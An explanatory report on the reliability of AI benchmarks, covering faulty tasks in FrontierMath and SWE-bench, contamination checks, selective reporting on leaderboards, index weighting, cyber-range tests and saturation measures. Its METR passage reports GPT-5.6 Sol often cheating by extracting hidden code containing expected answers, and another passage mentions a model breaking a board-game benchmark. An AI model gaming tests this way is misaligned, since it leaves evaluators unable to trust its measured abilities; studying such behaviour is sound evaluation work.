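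Benchmarks whose answers leave less room for dispute can still contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps largely unpublished. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, its AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI says that most of these flags are probably valid and promises new scores on a corrected set after human review. OpenAI's later figure of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 comes from the revised version of that tier, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

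The higher error rate changes how the old scores should be interpreted. Epoch AI had estimated that models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. Of the remaining 30%, subtracting 10% for errors left 20% that were apparently too hard for the models. But if a third of all the problems had errors, and most of those were among the ones no model had solved, then little or nothing of that 20% remains, and most of the unsolved problems may have had faulty answers.

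Test items can also become faulty after release. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. Its scoring code checks the contents of web pages, and it stopped working properly when some of the websites changed their layout. An audit quoted in the discussion of Humanity's Last Exam found that this made scores on the browser tasks 28% too low.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

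Coding benchmarks use automatic tests in place of an answer key. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real faults that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and must write its own fix. That fix must pass every test, including some that check that the fault is gone and others that check that nothing else has broken.

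The original SWE-bench had many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

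The auditors had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that are missing from the task description. For example, one task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests load a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for functionality that isn't in the description. The description of one such task covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three. The other 7 had assorted problems.

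The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, all of which a strong model had found difficult. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a lower limit because nobody audited the other 362. The audit also covered only failures, so it could not reveal tests so weak that they accept a bad repair. Even this lower limit is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet the best score had reached 97% by July 2026, so some model passed at least 67 of them. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some of the hidden requirements may be guessable. For example, a programmer who knows a project's conventions might well choose the expected function name. The other explanation is that the models had seen the answers.

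OpenAI has good evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task never specifies, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software gained this parameter in about version 4.1. To see how common this knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the full solution and 15 turns to draw details from the model it was questioning. One judge model graded how much that model reproduced, and a second checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce specifics for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini produced the wording of the problem and the exact fix.

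OpenAI's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real gains in software development. It shows that each model had already been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many or estimate what the models would have scored otherwise. The evidence is still enough to make small differences between top scores untrustworthy. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were nearly impossible.

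OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks on which the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

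This time an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

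*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI's figures are higher, in part because they also include solvable tasks whose tests are too lax. Those tasks make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the researcher's count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's figures fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, near the top of the independent audit's range.

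Lax tests and lucky guesses also explain how models could score 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro when only about 70% of its tasks are sound. A model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and some of those passes went to incomplete work. Because the faults both inflate and depress scores, lowering the maximum possible score cannot correct for them.

OpenAI has not named a replacement, but it now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Problem reports and tests from real projects were part of a long conversation between people who knew the code, so they often leave out what those people took for granted. SWE-bench Verified is still widely used, and companies and independent evaluators publish scores on it.

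### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

Until recently, a reader who wanted to know whether a benchmark was sound had to search for audits like these. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews that grade benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information for a verdict. It aims to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a batch announced later that month, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not decide on four others because they had published too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

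That last group matters because outsiders can't tell whether a benchmark they can't inspect is excellent or full of errors. Secrecy protects a test from contamination, but it leaves the checking to the owner. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found the benchmark's errors through its own review. Epoch AI now both makes and grades benchmarks, which is relevant when reading its reviews of tests that compete with its own.

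Epoch AI grades SWE-bench Verified as "flawed" but still runs it, with precautions that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes. It drops 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, tells the model not to alter the tests, and limits how much text the model can process. When Epoch AI overhauled this setup in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same. Readers therefore need to know about the setup as well as the grade for the items. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a similar effect on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, where one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings.

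### Detecting contamination and shortcuts

A model that recites a test item's solution when prompted must have been trained on that item. Failure to recite it is weak evidence that the item is new to the model, because the model may have retained enough to help it on the test, and a different prompt might have produced the solution. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on the files. Neither the filter nor the check works when somebody copies the questions to another website without the string.

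To estimate how much contamination has raised a model's score, evaluators need to compare it with the model's score on questions it can't have seen. GSM1k is a set of newly written problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested models on both in 2024 and found that some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The "significant performance drops" that Bean and colleagues mention therefore affect only some models.

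A fresh test of this kind works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. Epoch AI faced this problem with Slay the Spire, a card game that came out nearly a decade ago and is covered heavily in models' training data. Mantell and Stewart report that its researchers also tested models on the sequel, which appeared in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel, but that setting is easier in the sequel. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. In log-odds, the humans gain 1.2 and the model 1.0. This suggests that training data about the older game gave the model at most a small advantage, though the human figures are too rough to settle it.

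Fresh tests also miss small effects. With 1,000 old items and 1,000 new ones, and a model that scores about 90%, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so a drop of less than about 2.7 points could be chance. A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems in GSM8K's style without including any from the test. The model will then do well on both old and new items, so comparing the two scores won't show whether its skill extends to other kinds of problems.

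Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. In GSM8K's cookie problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. With five batches and 15 people, the answer becomes eight, and a model that still answers six is repeating a memorised answer. Evaluators can compare each altered item with its original, which lets them detect smaller drops in score than they could with a wholly new set. However, the alteration mustn't make the problem harder. With seven batches and 16 people, each person gets ten and a half cookies, and a lower score might only mean that the model is worse at fractions. Models are also sensitive to rephrasing in general, so a drop after a change of wording may reflect brittleness rather than memorisation. Nor will this check detect a model that has learnt the solution method from a leaked answer, because the model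 can apply that method to any numbers.

A third approach is to hold back some items when making the benchmark. If the makers choose these items at random, the public and private sets differ in difficulty only by chance, which solves the main problem of fresh tests. The protection weakens with use. Testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to that developer. Even if the developer never looks at them, it can try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which gradually fits the model to the private items. Bean and colleagues count this as contamination that arises in good faith. Held-out items also don't help when they come from a public source. For example, a private question about a famous bug is of little use if the fix has been online for years.

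Broken benchmark tasks can help detect whether a model has seen the answers. If a model solves a task that depends on a requirement missing from the instructions, it has either guessed well or seen the answer, and its written reasoning may show which, as GPT-5.2's did. Few evaluators would include such tasks on purpose, but an audit finds them without extra work.

Contamination can let a model answer correctly without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Models also find shortcuts during the test. In a coding task, the project's history may contain the human-written fix, and a model with access to it can look up the answer. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes everything recorded after the original bug report and blocks internet access. Comparing scores before and after such a change shows how much the shortcut raised them. This comparison only works for shortcuts that someone has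 thought of. Reading records of what the model did can uncover others, but it takes a lot of time, and a brief note in a long record is easy to miss. Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, a set of board games.

A simple version of the same check for multiple-choice tests is to hide the question and show the model only the options. If the model still does much better than guessing, the options contain clues to the answer. Even if it doesn't, it may still use weaker clues in the options when it can also see the question.

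### When a flawed test still ranks models correctly

Machine learning has advanced by using benchmarks, even though they have always had errors and leaks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The field's best-known example is ImageNet, which tests how well models recognise objects in pictures. In 2012 a neural network beat all its rivals on ImageNet and set off the current wave of AI. Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test in 2019 using the original method. Models scored more than 10 points lower on it, but their order hardly changed, so although the original scores overstated accuracy, they were still a good guide to which model was better.

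Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's items are broken, and two models, C and D, solve 80% and 85% of the sound ones. If each passes 5% of the broken items by luck, C scores 65% and D scores 69%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4, but D is still ahead. Now suppose that the benchmark was in C's training data and C passes half of the broken items. Its score rises to 74%, which puts it ahead of D even though it is the weaker model. With D still passing 5% of the broken items, C would take the lead by passing more than 25% of them.

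The ranking holds when the faults affect all models about equally, or when the gap between models is larger than the faults could produce. The first condition was plausible for ImageNet in 2012, and for GSM8K among models trained on much the same web pages. It fails when some developers filter their training data more carefully than others, or when a test rewards a habit that only some models have. Lax tests, like those in SWE-bench Pro, favour a model that makes quick partial repairs over one that does the whole job more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that a Stanford team estimated that about 5% of benchmarks have serious flaws, and warned that such flaws can place weaker models above better ones.

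The second condition explains why the same benchmark can be trustworthy for one comparison and useless for the next. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose about 26 points, from 49% in October 2024 to 74.9% in the summer of 2025. The 82 faulty tasks account for at most 16.4 of those points, so the rest must have come from tasks in which the auditors found no fault. Recall may have helped on those tasks too, but it would have had to help a great deal to produce the whole rise. However, the faulty tasks alone could have produced all of the next 6 points.

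As models improve, they come to answer nearly all the sound questions correctly, so flawed questions account for a growing share of the remaining differences in their scores. A benchmark can therefore rank models well for years and then stop doing so, even if its questions never change. Evaluators can test for this by removing the questions that auditors have flagged and ranking the models again. If the order stays the same, the flagged questions did not affect that ranking.

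A correct ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but a developer who has to decide whether a model can break into a computer network needs to know what the model can do. Tests that reject correct solutions are particularly dangerous for the developer, because they make a capable model look safer than it is.

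## How evaluation suites are chosen

People choose among hundreds of benchmarks for different purposes. A developer wants to show that its new model improves on the last one. A company that publishes rankings needs tests that still separate the leading models, while a safety evaluator needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous. The choice of tests can change a conclusion even when every score is correct.

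### What developers publish

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in the evaluation sections of 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, scores on 212 benchmarks for its assessment of a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). The two counts may be based on different definitions of a benchmark. Still, a large developer now has far more results for a new model than it could put in an announcement.

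When a developer runs many benchmarks and reports only some of them, a table of results can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a developer runs 200 benchmarks on a new model that is exactly as good as its predecessor. By chance, the new model will score higher by about two standard errors or more on roughly five of them. If the developer reports only those five, every gain in the table will pass the usual statistical test.

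Developers also have good reasons to drop some benchmarks and keep others. Scores on a saturated benchmark barely distinguish between models, and a familiar benchmark lets readers compare a new model with older ones. To check whether saturation explains a missing test, readers can compare the developer's latest results table with its previous one and look up the new model's independent score on that test. If the score is low, the developer did not drop the test because it was saturated.

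The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of records from two million of these contests, found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and didn't have to publish every result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

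The highest of several noisy ratings is on average too high, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 22 points too high.

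Private versions usually differ in quality, so a developer who picks the top scorer is also picking a better model. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report two different sizes for it. In one passage, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing twenty adds about 50. Both gains are larger than luck alone would produce at that margin of error.

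The Arena's organisers disputed the study. They said that the simulation was flawed, that any developer could test versions before release, and that they published ratings only for models that the developer released. Their reply is partly persuasive, because a developer that tests ten versions and releases the one people like best has made a more likeable product. But part of that version's rating still comes from luck. Most of the study's authors worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this in the paper.

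Private tests also give a developer more of the Arena's requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once.

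Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts there could have been before luck became a plausible explanation for a published lead. That number is higher when the versions are similar, because near-identical versions make the same mistakes, so trying more of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

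Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. Of the 394 leads between adjacent models, 391 were too small to distinguish from chance, even if every developer had tried only one version. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, so this result casts little doubt on large gaps. The other three leads varied in strength, and one would no longer be distinguishable from chance if the developer had tried just three versions.

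### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A company that tests many models itself under one set of rules avoids some of these problems, but it still has to decide which tests to run and how much each should count. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The table uses figures from the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

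| Test | What models do | Items | Weight | Private | In version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work that produces files | 91 | 15% | Yes | Kept |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 657 | 5% | Yes | Kept |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 100 | 5% | No | Kept |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes | New |
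| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% | No | Kept |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% | No | New |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes | Revised |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing them | 3,000 | 15% | Yes | Revised |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 1,000 | 10% | No | Revised |

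Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index's weight, a majority for the first time. The index no longer includes GDPval-AA (professional tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) or AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents).

Models still have plenty of room to improve on the new mix. On GDP.pdf, where an answer must meet every requirement to count, the best model scores 33%. FrontierCode tests whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's change, and a single serious fault reduces an attempt's score to zero. The best model scores 46% on it.

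HLE-Diamond replaces Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions whose answer keys drew much criticism. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the exam, refined it to 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both get 78% of the reasoning questions right, so the 4-point gap comes entirely from knowledge, where Opus scores 58% and Astra 50%. If reasoning questions made up 80% of the test, the gap would shrink to 1.6 points.

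The ranking on the whole index also depends on how the tests are weighted, and the data don't show that coding and science should each count for exactly a quarter. Opus 5.5 leads with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, but six models lead at least one of the nine tests. Moving FrontierCode's 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison 1.2 points in Astra's favour, which is about the size of Opus's lead.

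Small tests also make the index noisy. Half of its weight comes from FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt, which together have only 308 tasks. By the usual formula, the random selection of those tasks alone gives Opus 5.5's index score a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Yang and Chen found the same problem in a simple average of GSM8K and MMLU for one family of models, where GSM8K supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the sampling noise. A one-point lead in the index is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while a ten-point lead is hard to attribute to chance.

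Index makers also have to decide how to score refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score blends the two models. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted refusals against Fable 5. The blended score is more useful to a buyer, who will receive the older model's answers too, but less useful for finding out what Fable 5 itself can do.

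### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall matters to buyers, and to governments that want to know how soon powerful abilities will be available without restrictions. That gap was 3 points under version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and is 12 points under version 5, where the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 and Opus 5.5 scores 58.

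The published scores show which tests account for most of the new gap. Each test's contribution, in index points, is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 |
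| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 1 at most |

Kimi's FrontierCode figure is an upper limit, because the best open-weight model on that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. The last row is the remainder of the 12 points, and rounding in the index scores could change it by a point.

The two new tests account for more than half of the gap, and the two revised ones account for most of the rest. The two models score similarly on the other half of the index, which consists of four tests that Artificial Analysis kept and one that it revised lightly. Kimi has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the leading closed models had simply widened their lead since version 4.3, the wider gap should also appear on the four older tests, unless those tests are too easy to reveal it.

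Part of the change arises because version 5 spreads scores further apart in general. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points between its lowest and highest effort settings in version 5, up from 20 in version 4.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20, up from 10. The models were the same, so the new tests must have caused the increase. Widening the old 3-point gap by the same factors gives only 4 to 6 points. The remaining 6 to 8 points must come from either new tests in fields where Kimi is particularly weak or a change in which models Artificial Analysis compared.

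The pattern across tests suggests that the new mix accounts for most of the increase, but new models may account for some of it. Scores for Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro under version 4.3 would show how much each contributed, but the announcement doesn't include them or identify the models separated by the 3-point gap.

Private questions probably do not explain the gap. If open-weight models' earlier scores came from training on public tests, the gap should be widest on private tests. But among the four tests in the table, it is widest on the two public ones, HLE-Diamond (31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (25 points).

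The definition of "open-weight" matters even more than the choice of tests. Kimi's developer had not released the model's weights when Artificial Analysis published the index. The best model that people could download that day scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points. A government worried about what anyone could run in October 2026 should use that figure. A firm that wants a model for command-line work can ignore both numbers and look at Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi leads.

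### Choosing by sector or by expected value

An index that aims to measure useful work needs a rule for choosing which work to include. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, samples from the existing economy. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, chose 44 mostly computer-based occupations that pay well or employ many people, and asked experienced professionals for tasks from their jobs.

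SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, rejects that rule. Its paper *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can make good use of the strongest models. The benchmark covers eleven such fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it.

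Each rule can miss something important. Sampling by sector gives little weight to AI research, which employs few people but could speed up progress in every other field. It also reflects the economy as it was before AI. Sampling by expected revenue relies on a forecast. If AI revenue turns out to come from routine work in insurance offices, GDPx won't cover that work.

A labour ministry that wants to know which jobs are changing needs something like GDPval, while an investor in leading AI companies may learn more from GDPx. OpenAI, which made GDPval, sells models for office work, and SemiAnalysis, which made GDPx, sells research on the frontier of AI, so both have a commercial interest in the results. GDPx also relies on 14 specialised companies for its tasks.

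Kan and colleagues also object that GDPval's tasks are too simple for current models because OpenAI designed them before AI agents were in wide use. OpenAI could address this by writing harder tasks for the same 44 occupations. Kan and colleagues say that GDPval, or a version of it, remains the most popular general benchmark in major model announcements, even though Artificial Analysis has dropped its version from the Intelligence Index.

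GDPx has the opposite problem. Nearly every model scores exactly zero in finance and law, so the results in those fields can't yet be used to tell which models are better. Safety filters also lower some models' scores. Because filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that excludes those fields. For cybersecurity, they rank Muse Wonder Full as the best available model. That ranking is useful to customers who have to work within the filters, but it is weak evidence of which model has the greatest underlying ability.

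### Tests that can rule out an ability

Safety evaluators have to measure a model's underlying ability, because safeguards can fail. Anthropic says it releases the same model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. A low score for Fable on a hacking test might show only that its safeguards worked.

METR had the 212 benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It still spent its ten working days of access running a few tasks of its own. In one, called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible.

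The reason for this choice is clearer in METR's report on Opus 5.5 three weeks later. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Most benchmarks give only indirect evidence of this. A handful of long research tasks can't give a precise estimate, but they resemble the work that AI might speed up. Running them also makes METR less dependent on results from the developer, although Anthropic could review and edit the text of both summaries before METR approved the final version.

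Even a set of hard tasks may not reveal the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find that limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on the general trend in AI progress and on information from Anthropic.

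Later that month, METR had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400. METR did not trust any of these figures, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), described these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

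A test can rule out an ability only if the model fails and a model with that ability would have passed. A passing result shows only a minimum level of ability, so evaluators can't use a saturated test as reassurance that a model lacks stronger abilities.

Near-saturated tests caused confusion in 2026, when commentators compared the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks, and newer tests with more headroom, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference.

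The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

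That result showed that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a weak network, but not whether a model could take over a strong one. A later model that finished The Last Ones every time would not have shown this either. AISI therefore built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency responsible for defending computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range, Zero Energy, which represents a large organisation with stronger security. The Last Ones contains weaknesses planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy's designers left no deliberate way in, so a model has to find one they overlooked.

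GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

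Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under the test's conditions, but they set no upper limit. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, distinguished the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a model that could break into a much better protected system.

The result doesn't show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-guarded company. AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attack either. AISI had noted that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. A model that sets off many alarms could do well on such a range but be caught quickly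 in a real network.

Including tasks that no current model can do leaves an evaluation suite room to measure stronger models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a suite with four levels of difficulty that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite, so those challenges can still measure improvement. On Irregular's set of short, separate exercises, Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, which leaves almost no room to measure a stronger model. How reassuring the Elite result is depends on the number of challenges and attempts, and on whether a model able to do serious harm would solve those challenges.

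OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities include a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out that level. OpenAI expanded its tests of the safeguards without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it.

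## Saturation measured on leaderboards

The simplest way to decide when a benchmark no longer helps to compare strong models is to set a fixed score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated once leading models pass 90%. This rule doesn't account for errors in the answer key, which lower the highest score a correct model can get, or for the gaps between models. A large test on which five models score 91%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99% still separates them well.

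Akhtar and colleagues look at the gaps instead. Their study of 60 text benchmarks appeared in February 2026 and later at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They drew mainly on the 190 benchmarks in developers' reports, keeping those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a usable leaderboard. They then added others to cover missing areas such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark, a team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores, along with properties such as age, size, language and who wrote the items.

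### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise in that gap. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth-best, both as fractions, on a test of n items.

- The standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/√n).
- The standard error of the difference, D, is √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n).
- The normalised range, R, is (s₁ − s₅)/D.
- The saturation index is exp(−R²).

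If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

The ordinary standard error divides by n, while this one divides by an effective size of √n, so a test of 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. The 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues wanted to stop the largest from looking unsaturated merely because of their size.

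Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth scores 92%. D is then 6.2 points, R is 0.48 and the index is 0.79, which is high. With the same scores but the full test size, D is 1.1 points, R is 2.7 and the index is 0.0006, which is very low.

### Why the ranking is steadier than the bands

Replacing the square root of the test size n with n itself raises every index to the power √n. If all tests were equally long, the indices would keep the same order, but nearly all of them would move towards zero. The band limits don't change, so most benchmarks move to a different band.

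The table shows this for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through. MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems, LiveBench has regularly updated questions in several subjects, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column is calculated from their published figures using the full test size.

| Benchmark | Items | First to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full test size |
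|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
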